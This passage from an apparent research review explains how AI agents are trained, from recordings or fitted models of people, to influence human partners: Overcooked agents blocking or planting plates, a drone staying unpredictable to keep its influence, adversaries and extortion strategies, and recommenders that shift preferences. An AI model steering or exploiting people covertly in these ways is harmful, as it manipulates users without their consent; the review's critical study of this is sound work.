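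Ordinary deep Q-learning does badly on fixed recordings. When it overestimates the value of a move during live practice, it tries the move, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. When it learns only from recordings, it can't correct its estimate for a move that nobody made. The error also spreads to earlier steps, because the estimated value of each step depends on the highest estimate at the next one.

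Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to prevent this. In each round of training, it looks for the values $Q$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\right] + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_D$ means the average over the recorded steps.

- The first term is the usual Q-learning error. The target $y$ is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the current estimate for the next situation, assuming that the agent acts by its current policy from there. Hong and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.
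- The term with the logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over all six actions. It is large whenever any action has a high value, whether or not anyone took it.
- The last term subtracts the value of the action that the recorded player took. High values therefore cost little when they belong to recorded actions.
- The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty matters. At 0, the method is ordinary Q-learning.

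Suppose players in one situation always moved left, and the agent's current value estimates are 2 for moving left and 3 for moving right (ignoring the other four actions). The penalty is $\log(e^2 + e^3) - 2 = 1.31$. If the estimate for moving right drops to 1, the penalty falls to 0.31, and the agent now prefers moving left, the move it has evidence for.

The part in brackets is the same loss that Dezfouli and colleagues used to fit their learner model, with a softmax that turns values into probabilities. Here it scores predictions of the recorded player whose role the agent takes over. A very large $\lambda$ would make the agent imitate that player, while a moderate one can let it depart from what people usually did when the recorded rewards favor doing so strongly enough.

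### Joining pieces of different recordings

People in the recordings mostly did the next available job and rarely tried to influence each other. Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could still discover how to influence its partner in a way no one had demonstrated.

In one test, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter beside its partner and leave to fetch ingredients for the next soup. In one game, the partner dropped the onion they were carrying and used the plate to serve the soup. Hong and colleagues verified that the recordings contained no example of this whole tactic, only of its parts. Some players had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter, and others had found a plate beside them and used it.

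Offline reinforcement learning can join such parts, which is known as stitching, because it assigns values to situations regardless of which recording they came from. Suppose that a delivery by the partner is worth 2 points and one by the agent 1, and that recorded players who found a plate beside them delivered a soup 15 steps later. The situation "plate on the counter beside the partner" then has a value of $2 \times 0.99^{15} = 1.72$. Training passes this value one step back to the action of putting the plate there, which gets a value of 1.70 even though the recorded players who put a plate down earned nothing from it. If the agent could instead deliver the soup itself in ten steps, that would be worth 0.90, so it should put the plate down.

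Some partners ignore the plate. If those partners deliver nothing, placing the plate is worthwhile in this example only when at least 53% of partners use it. The agent doesn't calculate that percentage separately, because the average value of the situation already reflects how often recorded partners used the plate.

An agent that imitates people can't weigh tactics this way. It learns what players usually did with a plate in their hands, whether or not it was useful.

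The recordings were better suited to stitching than ordinary play would have been. In five of the 25, Hong and colleagues had secretly offered one player a small reward for moving ingredients to counters. This probably produced many more examples of people leaving things near their partners. Ordinary recordings alone might contain too few of the pieces needed for stitching.

Stitching can also make a coincidence look like influence. The recorded players who picked up a nearby plate may already have been on their way to serve a soup, and would have fetched a plate from somewhere else if that one hadn't been there. An agent trained on these recordings would then overestimate how often leaving a plate nearby would lead a partner to serve soup. The records that Dezfouli and colleagues used for the two-option task mostly avoid this problem, because the rewards were random and so couldn't depend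 on what the person was about to do.

### Inferring what the partner is trying to do

To avoid that mistake, the agent needs some idea of what its partner intends, which it has to infer from the partner's behaviour. Researchers call this inferred intention a latent strategy.

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) used latent strategies to influence other robots. Its method, LILI, assumes that the other player keeps to one strategy for a whole round and may change it before the next. A neural network summarises the last round as eight numbers that represent the predicted next strategy. The agent then learns which of its actions lead the other player to adopt strategies that benefit the agent.

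In one test of LILI, a robot played air hockey against another robot that always shot away from the place where its last shot had been blocked. LILI ended up blocking 91% of shots, compared with 44% for a standard learning algorithm without a model of the opponent. The LILI robot also got a bonus for blocking on the left, and it learned to make its opponent aim left 41% of the time. The maximum possible was about 50% because of the opponent's rule.

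Cooking partners change their minds in the middle of a game, so Hong and colleagues let the latent strategy $z$ change at every step. Their encoder $f$ infers it from the recent history $h$, and a second network, the decoder $d$, uses it to predict what happens next. They train both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_D\left[\log d(s' \mid s, a, z)\right] - \mathbb{E}_D\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\right]$$

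The first term rewards accurate predictions of the next situation. Nobody has to label the recordings with the players' intentions, because a $z$ counts as useful if it improves the predictions.

The second term measures how far the inferred strategy has moved from $p_0$, the encoder's estimate from the previous step, and so discourages sudden jumps. If the variance stays at 1, moving one of the numbers in $z$ by 2 in a single step adds $2^2/2 = 2$ to the penalty, while moving it by 0.5 on each of four steps adds 0.5 in total. The encoder can still change its estimate quickly, but only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

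Hong and colleagues simplified this for Overcooked, where the partner's strategy mainly affects where the partner goes. Their encoder turns the last four situations into eight numbers, $z$, from which the decoder predicts which of the six actions the partner will take. The agent's values then become $Q(s, a, z)$, trained with the same conservative penalty as before.

#### Blocking the onions

In one of the kitchens where all-tomato soups earned double, the agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions, but only while the partner seemed to be heading for them. Once the partner turned towards the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work.

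Blocking takes time that the agent could spend cooking, so the agent should decide whether to block based on where the partner is going. Suppose blocking gains 0.6 points when the partner wants onions and loses 0.3 when the partner already wants tomatoes. If partners are equally likely to want either, an agent that always blocks gains 0.15 on average, and one that blocks only when the partner wants onions gains 0.3. The improvement comes from reacting to the partner, as it did for the closed-loop adversaries in the two-option task.

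Hong and colleagues aim for long-term influence, where a partner who has been blocked often enough stops going for onions even when the way is free. But an encoder that is given four situations from a game of 400 steps can identify little more than where the partner is going now, and can't track how often the agent has blocked them. The agent may still cause a lasting change, and the discount factor lets later rewards count, but the agent can detect the change only from the partner's last few moves. The learner model in the two-option task, by contrast, updates its internal state throughout the session.

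### Ten people in the kitchen

Hong and colleagues tested the two methods separately, each in two kitchens.

| | Joining pieces of recordings | Inferring the partner's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings, each 1,200 steps long | 20 of ordinary play, 5 with the secret counter task | 20 for each kitchen |
| What the recorded players knew | Nothing about the later bonuses | One knew about the tomato bonus, and the other knew only that some information was missing |
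| Soups that earned double | Those the partner delivered in one kitchen, all-tomato soups in the other | All-tomato soups |

The recordings in the last column were meant to contain attempts at influence, because one player had a reason to change what the other was doing. So the claim that nobody had demonstrated the agent's tactic applies only to the stitching study.

The same ten people tested all the agents, in 30 games of 400 steps for each agent and kitchen. The paper shows the scores as bars without printed values, so only their order is clear.

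In the stitching study, the agent trained with offline reinforcement learning scored higher than an agent that imitated all the recordings and one that imitated only the ten best. It also beat Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent in a simulator with a population of other artificial players and uses no human data. Its lead over the imitators was larger when some soups earned double than under the ordinary rules, probably because the recorded players didn't know about the bonus and so gave the imitators little to copy.

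In the study of latent strategies, the agent that inferred its partner's strategy scored highest, clearly beating an imitator, plain offline reinforcement learning and a version of LILI adapted to recordings. An agent that received the same recent history but had no separate training in predicting the partner came second or third, since its comparison with LILI isn't stated. Hong and colleagues suspect that learning about the partner and learning how to influence them work better as separate tasks. It may also help that every step of a recording contains an action to predict, whereas rewards arrive only when someone delivers a soup.

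If the games were divided evenly, each person played three with each agent in each kitchen, or at least 54 in all. People would have improved as they played, and Hong and colleagues don't report the order in which participants met the agents. A later study, *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), had 40 people play Overcooked with six agents each, in random order, and used five separately trained copies of each agent. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested 73 people and used eight copies. Both studies measured how well the agents coordinated with people, not whether the agents changed what people did.

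### Better teamwork or influence?

The score measures the whole team, so it can rise because the agent influenced its partner or because the agent cooked well and adapted to what its partner was doing. Hong and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for influence, none of them conclusive.

Hong and colleagues first compare the reward in the last 100 steps with the reward in the first 100. It rose considerably in both studies, which they take as a sign that coordination improved. But every game starts with empty pots, so the reward could rise even if neither player changed how they played. A pair that needs 60 steps to deliver its first soup and 25 steps for each one after that would deliver two soups in the first 100 steps and four in the last 100. Hong and colleagues report this rise only for their own agents. The comparison would be much more convincing if they also showed that the imitators'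 scores rose by less.

They also paired the agents from the latent-strategy study with a scripted partner that always picked up onions. All the agents scored about the same with this partner, so the winner's lead with real people didn't come from better cooking alone. But the test doesn't show that the lead came from influence, because a partner that never varies gives an agent nothing to adapt to. An agent that was good at predicting people and keeping out of their way would also do better with real partners and no better with the script.

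The clearest evidence comes from example games, such as the one in which the partner dropped an onion to use the plate. They show that the tactic can work, but not how often.

In the kitchen where deliveries by the partner earned double, the score depends directly on what the partner does, but a large number of deliveries wouldn't prove influence. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) found that people playing Overcooked with an AI were more inclined to deliver dishes than to load the pot, with no sign that the AI was trying to make them do so. This habit would have helped every agent, so a difference between agents can still be evidence of influence.

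A simple, direct test would be to randomize where the agent puts the plate. Whenever it was about to put a plate beside its partner, the software could let it do so half the time, at random, and otherwise make it put the plate elsewhere. The difference in how often partners then served the soup would be the effect of putting the plate beside them. Blocking could be tested the same way, by counting how often partners went for tomatoes afterwards.

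### Other models of a changing partner

Earlier experiments give even less evidence of influence on people. Xie and colleagues' air hockey robot blocked 29 of 40 shots by one expert, compared with 18 for the standard algorithm. But that robot used a version of LILI that only predicted the opponent's next strategy without trying to influence it. The full version had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which worked against another robot but often failed when a person shot imperfectly.

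LILI's successor, described in *RILI* (2022), did learn with human users. It is first trained with four kinds of simulated partner so that it can adjust to people who change in different ways. With all three groups of users, it earned more reward than an earlier method. But the researchers worried that everyone would behave alike, so they told each group which pattern to follow when changing its strategy. The result shows that the robot could learn a pattern people were acting out, which is probably easier than learning how people change on their own.

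Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, object that a latent strategy represents a person's beliefs only implicitly, so a robot can't use it to teach the person a correct belief. Their model instead tracks a specific belief, such as how strongly the person thinks a robot arm responds to commands. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, predicts how this belief changes with experience. The robot then trains against the fitted model, much as the adversary trained against the learner model.

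In one experiment, people used hand gestures to guide a robot arm around four points. The arm consistently drifted to one side, which people had to learn to correct. Twelve people supplied the training data by learning without help, and ten others took part in the test. The teaching robot mixed its own commands in equal parts with each person's. It had learned to start by exaggerating the drift, which made the drift easier to notice. People's commands were closer to the ideal ones with the teaching robot than without it (p = 0.001).

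Participants didn't report improving or understanding the robot better. Tian and colleagues suggest that sessions of about a minute were too short for people to notice the difference. They don't report testing people after the robot stopped helping, so it's unclear how much people learned that they could use on their own. Still, the study is better evidence of influence than the Overcooked scores, because it compares what people themselves did with and without the attempt to influence them.

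### Recordings or a simulated person

Offline reinforcement learning and the learner model need similar amounts of data. The 25 recordings in the stitching study contain 30,000 steps, and the records used for the two-option adversary contain about 48,400 choices. But the choices came from 484 people, while the recordings involved at most 50. With so few people, an agent's training data may lack some common ways of playing.

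The learner model also needs a simulator for everything other than the person, which is trivial for two squares on a screen, possible for a video game, and difficult for a real kitchen. Offline reinforcement learning needs no simulator, but the recordings must contain a useful variety of actions by the player the agent will replace. A designer can try out new schedules on a learner model but, with only recordings, is limited to what people happened to do.

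The conservative penalty, which the adversary's training lacked, makes an agent trained with offline reinforcement learning less likely to choose unfamiliar moves. But the penalty applies to unrecorded actions in recorded situations, so it offers less protection when a series of familiar moves leads to a new situation. For example, a partner whom the agent has blocked ten times in a row may get angry and start blocking back. This is covariate shift again, and an agent that receives only the last four situations as input would have trouble detecting the change.

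The learner model is easier to examine before anyone plays. Its weights are hard to interpret, but the designer can run thousands of simulated sessions, look at the adversary's tactics and estimate the bias. In the two-option task, that estimate was about six points too high. A table of values shows that putting a plate down is worth 1.70 points, but not what the partner will do with it. The latent-strategy method falls in between because the designer can compare its predictions of the partner's next action with recordings it hasn't used. Tian and colleagues' model is the easiest to inspect because its main output is a statement about what the person believes.

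This evidence doesn't show which method influences people more. Hong and colleagues didn't compare their agent with one trained against a fitted model of a person, although both methods could be used in the game Overcooked.

### Influence that wears off

Hong and colleagues' agent can adjust when its partner changes strategy, but it assumes that the way people change stays the same. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues criticise both this method and LILI for that assumption in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025). People who keep meeting the same tactic may learn to ignore it.

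Sagheb and colleagues showed this with a different kind of agent, a simulated self-driving car designed to make people slow down. It treated each meeting as a new game and assumed the driver would always respond in the way that earned the driver the most. Forty-five people online and ten at a driving simulator each met the car 36 times. At first they often gave way, but by the end the online participants passed the car more often and those at the simulator got further along the road. The simulator drivers had practised to near-expert level before the car appeared, so the change probably wasn't just better driving.

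Two further experiments tested agents that take account of how people adapt. In one, eleven people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone, 25 times with each of two control programs. One program chose its movements partly to keep people unsure of what the drone was trying to do. It switched unpredictably between pushing ahead and giving way early, and it had to back off less than the other program. In the other experiment, 20 people drove alongside a car with three programs, 30 times each on a highway and at an intersection. Only the program that modelled how people's reactions change was still slowing them down at the end. Adding random noise to the older program's movements didn't preserve its influence.

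Most other recent work with recorded data has a different purpose. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses recordings of people making decisions with an AI's help to learn what kind of help to offer and when. Its two objectives are that people decide accurately and that they learn the task. A person who understood what such a system was doing would have little reason to resist it. The drone kept its influence by making its goal hard to guess. That would be a strange strategy for a cooking partner, because someone who knew that tomatoes earned double would presumably just use tomatoes.

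## Using the same method to help groups cooperate

The fairness-seeking trustee was an early sign that the method can benefit the people it steers. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have since trained "social planners", which set the conditions under which a group plays a game. In three of their studies, they followed the same steps as the adversarial work. They recorded people playing, fitted virtual players to the records, trained a planner against those virtual players and tested it on new people. The first study cites Dezfouli and colleagues as part of the work it builds on.

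All three games are social dilemmas, in which a group does best if everyone contributes, but each person can gain by letting the others contribute instead. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of such research, notes that these games often have several stable outcomes, some much worse for everyone than others. A planner might help a group reach a good outcome.

### Dividing a public fund

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a planner to divide the proceeds of a joint investment. Four people play ten rounds. In each round, a "head" player receives 10 coins and three "tail" players each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Each player chooses how many coins to put into a public fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and the planner decides each player's share.

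The planner was compared mainly with three payout rules, each based on an idea of fairness. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 times what each player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays each player according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed. Suppose the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes all 4 of theirs, so the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The table shows what each rule pays in this example and how real players voted between that rule and the planner's.

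| Rival rule | Head player gets back | Each tail player gets back | Votes for the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule removes that problem but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule gives a rich player little reason to take part. In the example, the head player ends the round with 8.9 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing.

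The virtual players were recurrent networks that predicted a person's next contribution from everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts. In pilot games, people's votes depended most on how much each rule had paid them relative to their endowment, so Koster and colleagues made the virtual players vote on that basis. They then trained the planner to win as many virtual votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest rival in simulation. After testing a planner on people, they used the new data to refit the virtual players and retrain the planner. Dezfouli and colleagues had proposed this loop but ran it only once.

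Real players tried two rules for ten rounds each and then voted. The votes set each rule's odds of governing a final block of paid rounds, so people had a reason to vote for the rule they wanted. The planner won more votes overall than each of the three rival rules, but in the most unequal groups its 47.4% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule was statistically no different from a tie. It also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, who were former players with about an hour of training and earned £2 per vote.

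The planner's rule was close to liberal egalitarian, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

Koster and colleagues also trained a planner against virtual players that maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, this planner paid mostly the tail players, who cast three of the four votes. The head player soon stopped contributing, which left the whole group poorer. 57.2% of participants preferred the planner trained on human data. Using a wrong model of people led to worse results here, as it did for the adversaries.

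### Recommending who plays with whom

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), sixteen people form a network and play 15 rounds. In each round, a player either cooperates, which costs 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10, or defects, which costs nothing. A cooperator with six neighbours pays 0.30 to give away 0.60. The planner then recommends links to add or cut, which players can refuse, but it doesn't handle money.

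McKee and colleagues modelled people with a formula rather than a recurrent network. It gave the probability that a virtual player would cooperate, based on the player's number of neighbours, how many and what fraction of them had just cooperated, and a number for the player's disposition. Four further probabilities determined how often a player accepted different kinds of recommendation. The researchers fitted these numbers to the behaviour of people in the comparison groups. They trained the planner to increase the players' earnings and also scored it on the quality of its recommendations.

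| Planner | People | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes the network | 176 | 42.8% |
| Recommends changes at random | 208 | 57.0% |
| Separates defectors from cooperators by a written rule | 176 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 208 | 77.7% |

Cooperation began at 69.5% on average, so it rose only with the trained planner. The virtual players were based on data from comparison groups, so at least some of those groups must have played before the groups with the trained planner. The go/no-go experiment had the same weakness, but the gap in results is much larger here. Cooperation also fell in two follow-up experiments, which counts against an explanation based on timing. In one, a planner made the network about as dense as the trained planner had, without regard to how people behaved. In the other, a planner added as many links as it could.

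Earlier methods cut defectors off, but the trained planner recommended moves that put defectors in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. Defectors still earned at least as much on average as cooperators, so higher earnings don't explain why people cooperated. McKee and colleagues think a preference for fairness and a tendency to conform probably played a part. The virtual players had no such motives. They modelled only a statistical link between neighbours' behaviour and a player's next choice, which was enough to train a planner that worked on people.

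### A pool that can run out

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave a planner control of a pool of 200 units. Each round, the planner offered units to four players, who kept part and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool couldn't exceed 200.

If the planner offers each player 50 units and each returns 36, the pool refills completely, since $4 \times 36 \times 1.4 = 201.6$. If one player keeps all 50 units, the pool drops to about 151, but that player earns 50 instead of 14.

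The virtual players in this study were recurrent networks fitted to 537 games, with the same kind of cell as the learner model. The planner also had a memory of the game so far, and was scored on the total that the players kept over 40 rounds. Forty groups of people played with the planner, and 40 played with each of three written rules. One rule shared the pool equally, one shared it in proportion to what each player had returned in the last round, and one was halfway between the two.

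Equal sharing usually emptied the pool. Proportional sharing kept it going in 60% of games, but never with all four players, because anyone who once returned nothing received no further offers. With the trained planner, the pool lasted in 65% of games, and the players' total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule. Earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, was just above 0.2, compared with almost 0.4.

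The planner usually stopped making offers to a player who returned nothing, but only for one to five rounds, and then made a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller. Koster and colleagues turned the second habit into a formula, in which a fraction

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

of the pool $R$ goes to everyone equally, and the rest goes to players in proportion to what they last returned. A full pool is shared equally, but at 190 units only 32% is, and at 180 units only 10%.

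The researchers explained this rule in words to new players. Under the rule, players earned about as much as they did under the trained planner, with less inequality. A second planner, trained on more data, later earned players more than the rule did, but like the first planner, it led to more inequality.

In a final experiment, the same groups played three games in a row. Total earnings grew from the first game to the third under the second planner but fell under the proportional rule. Unlike the simulated self-driving car's influence, the planner's therefore didn't wear off, at least over three games. Benign influence can fade, however. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people a default amount to take from a shared resource. A low default reduced what people took only for a while, and its effect faded faster than a high default's.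 The effect may wear off because a default doesn't change what people gain by taking more.

### What changes with the objective

| System | What it controls | What its training rewards | What people can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option adversary | Which options pay | Choices of the target action | Nothing, short of guessing the scheme |
| Redistribution planner | Shares of a public fund | Votes | See every payout, then vote |
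| Network planner | Recommended links | Players' earnings and the quality of its recommendations | Refuse a recommendation |
| Pool planner | Offers from the pool | Total kept by the players | See every offer, but not vote |

The planners earn nothing themselves, so any gain goes to the players, though not equally. In the trust game, by contrast, the earnings-maximising adversary kept whatever it didn't repay.

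The adversary's and the pool planner's tactics are more alike than their objectives. The adversary repays the largest share to investors who have sent very little, and the planner makes generous offers to players it has just excluded. In both cases, generosity raises what the person gives next. The adversary later stops repaying because its score depends on what it keeps, while the planner keeps making offers because its score depends on what the players keep. Koster and colleagues found that the planner's offers predicted what people returned better than past returns predicted its offers, and they describe the planner as coaxing players to reciprocate.

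A fitted model of people can be used for harm as well as good. A designer could use the same procedure to train a planner that leaves the virtual players from the pool study with as little as possible, though the model would be less reliable for this purpose if the records contained little exploitative play.

### Does a good objective make steering acceptable?

One argument for using the method this way is that leaving people alone also did harm: groups in the network game did worse when nobody changed their links, and equal sharing usually emptied the pool. Someone also has to decide how to divide a common fund. Unlike people in the two-option task, players can try two ways of dividing it and choose between them. If most prefer one, that is a better reason to adopt it than a designer's opinion.

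But a designer still has to choose the objective, and even a well-meant objective can miss what people want. This is clearest in the pool study, where the designers chose total earnings. The second planner raised total earnings more than the written rule did, but players rated the written rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play with it again. The ratings may partly reflect how the two policies were presented, because the researchers explained the written rule but told the planner's groups only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible. Even so, a designer who looked only at total earnings would have picked the option that people liked less.

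Training a planner to win votes gives the players part of the decision, but the designer still chooses majority voting, which lets three tail players outvote one head player. When the planner beat the liberal egalitarian rule, 793 of 1,744 voters opposed it. The 2022 study acknowledges the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggests adding protections for minorities to the objective. It also says that it offers a way to design policies and is not arguing for government by AI.

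A vote is also weaker evidence of consent when a system has trained to win it. The redistribution planner had few ways to win votes except by paying people well, because the virtual players voted only on their payouts. If people mostly remember the last two rounds, and a more detailed model of voters had captured this, a planner trained with that model could pay badly for eight rounds, pay generously for two and win the vote. The actual planner couldn't easily do this because it had no memory and didn't receive the round number. These restrictions, which were separate from its objective, protected the players.

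Players also had limited knowledge of what they were voting on. According to the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), they saw two referees, called A and B, and each player's earnings before and after the referee stepped in. They had to work out the rules from experience and didn't know which referee was an AI. Someone who votes for referee A accepts a way of dividing money, but hasn't agreed to let a system use predictions of their reactions to change how much they contribute. Similarly, a player in the network game can refuse a link, but can't tell from a single recommendation that the planner places defectors among cooperators. McKee and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They suggest letting people opt out of such a system altogether, and ask who should direct it.

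Letting each person choose the goal removes some of these objections, but not all. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that helps people reach a goal they have stated, such as recovering the use of a shoulder through physical therapy, by changing how much weight they give to the future or how burdensome the exercises feel. The system's score drops when a person quits, whether they gave up in a moment of weakness or thought it over and decided the therapy wasn't worth the effort. Agreeing to a goal at the start doesn't settle whether the system may keep trying to influence someone who has changed their mind.

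A designer can further address the objection by using the model to find a good rule and then publishing it. The pool study did this with its formula. McKee and colleagues also wrote a simple version of their planner's strategy, based only on people's last choices and the round number, and it raised cooperation about as much as the original. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) likewise reduces a trained planner to readable rules for sharing resources on a network.

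When people know the rule, they can judge how it will affect them, and the designer can test whether it still works. The formula for the pool still worked when people knew it. The two-option adversary would probably fail this test, because people who knew that it hid the other option's rewards on trials when they were likely to pick the target could switch to the other option.

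## How far the results carry to AI systems in use

The adversaries and planners worked in games whose rules the researchers had written. AI systems in everyday use have less control over people. A recommender feed chooses the posts or videos each user sees, and a chat assistant chooses only its own words. The table lists the four advantages the adversary had in the two-option task and shows how far these systems share them.

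| | Two-option task | Recommender feed | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of feedback | Complete | Over what users see in the app | Over its own replies |
| Repetition | 100 identical choices in one sitting | The same kind of choice, thousands of times over years | Varied conversations, rarely about the same decision twice |
| Model of the person | Fitted to 484 people doing a similar task | Can be fitted to the users' own records | Usually no separate model, only general training on human writing and ratings |
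| Warning | None | Users know that software picks the posts, but not what it optimises | Users know they are talking to an AI, but can't see its instructions |

A feed has more of these advantages than an assistant does. Its operator has better records than Dezfouli and colleagues, who had about 100 choices per person and then had to steer different people. But people in the two-option task could learn about an option only by choosing it, whereas someone using a feed can close the app or hear from a friend about a news story it left out.

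The effect of not warning people is harder to estimate. The learner model provides no evidence on this, because nobody was trying to exploit the people whose choices it was trained on. Experiments on extortion give some idea of how people react when someone tries to exploit them.

### How people respond to extortion

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), each player earned €0.30 if both cooperated and €0.10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned €0.50 and the cooperator nothing.

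A player in the game can reward the other for cooperating but still keep most of the gain. The most extortionate program in the experiment defected in the first round and then followed a simple rule.

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the program cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69% |
| Only the human cooperated | 54% |
| The human defected | 0% |

If the human always cooperates, the program settles into cooperating on about 64% of rounds. The human then earns $0.64 \times 0.30$, or about €0.19 per round, and the program about €0.37. If the human always defects, both earn €0.10. Over a long game, the rule fixes the relation between the two players' average earnings, whatever the human does:

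$$\pi_{\text{human}} - 0.10 = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\pi_{\text{program}} - 0.10)$$

Cooperating nearly doubles the human's earnings, but the program gains three times as much from it. A trained system could plausibly find such a strategy by itself. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained against simple learners learned policies that closely resembled extortion.

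Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The generous programs sometimes cooperated even after the human had defected. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, the instructions mentioned only an "opponent" and didn't say whether it was a person.

The extortionate programs earned more than every one of their human opponents, but extortion was a poor way to make money. The strongly extortionate program averaged €0.192 per round, about half of what it would have earned under full cooperation, while the strongly generous one averaged €0.237. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing against extortionate programs refused to cooperate, compared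 with one in 30 of those playing against generous ones.

Cooperating ten percentage points less often cost a person about €0.011 per round and the strongly extortionate program about €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the reduced cooperation as punishment for unfairness, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. But a simpler habit, copying the opponent's last move, could explain much of the result. People cooperated 81.1% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Someone who copies the last move will cooperate less with an extortioner even without noticing the extortion.

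#### Knowing that the opponent is a machine

People gave in to extortion more when they knew they were playing a computer and had time to learn. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had 256 students play against the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs. Games lasted either 60 or 500 rounds, and only some participants knew their opponent was a computer.

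In long games where people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program earned 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26, compared with the 3 that mutual cooperation earns. People's cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The extortionate program did better only when the games were long and people knew about the computer. In short games with a known computer the two programs tied, and when people didn't know, the generous program did better in both short and long games.

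Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. If so, the resistance in the 2014 experiment offers little reassurance about feeds and assistants, because their users know they are dealing with software and often use it for years. Telling people that they face an AI might make them easier to exploit, unless they also learn what it is trying to do. Unlike the people who followed the two-option adversary, though, these students had a good reason to give in, because cooperation raised their own earnings.

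#### Power and visibility

Whether extortion between people succeeds depends heavily on who can leave or retaliate. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried extortion but succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation.

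Unequal power can make extortion pay. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* gave one player more power than the other and, in one version, allowed partners to be replaced. In that version, powerful players who extorted averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1. When the powerful player didn't extort, both averaged 22.1. An outside reward can have a similar effect. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortion paid only once the researchers added a €10 bonus, and the extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted. A platform with millions of users and few competitors looks more like the powerful player than an equal partner, since losing one user hardly affects it.

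If the system keeps learning, people who hold out for fair treatment may lead it to behave better. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) shows in theory that a player who insists on fairness can steer an extortioner towards fair play if the extortioner adapts to maximise its own earnings. The 2020 adversaries couldn't adapt in this way because their training had ended. A system that its operator retrains on recent data could, but it could also learn to exploit people in ways they don't notice.

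That possibility limits what we can learn from the extortion experiments, because their participants saw every move the opponent made, whereas people in the two-option task never saw the rewards they missed. The extortion experiments therefore apply better to the trust game, where unfairness is visible, than to a feed that leaves things out.

### Recommenders that change what people like

Many recommenders learn to raise engagement (how much people click, watch or reply). Some preferences are easier to serve than others, so a recommender that plans ahead can raise engagement by changing what its users like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using a method similar to the one used to train the adversaries. They fitted a neural network to records of users choosing from lists of items, then trained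 a recommender against that network.

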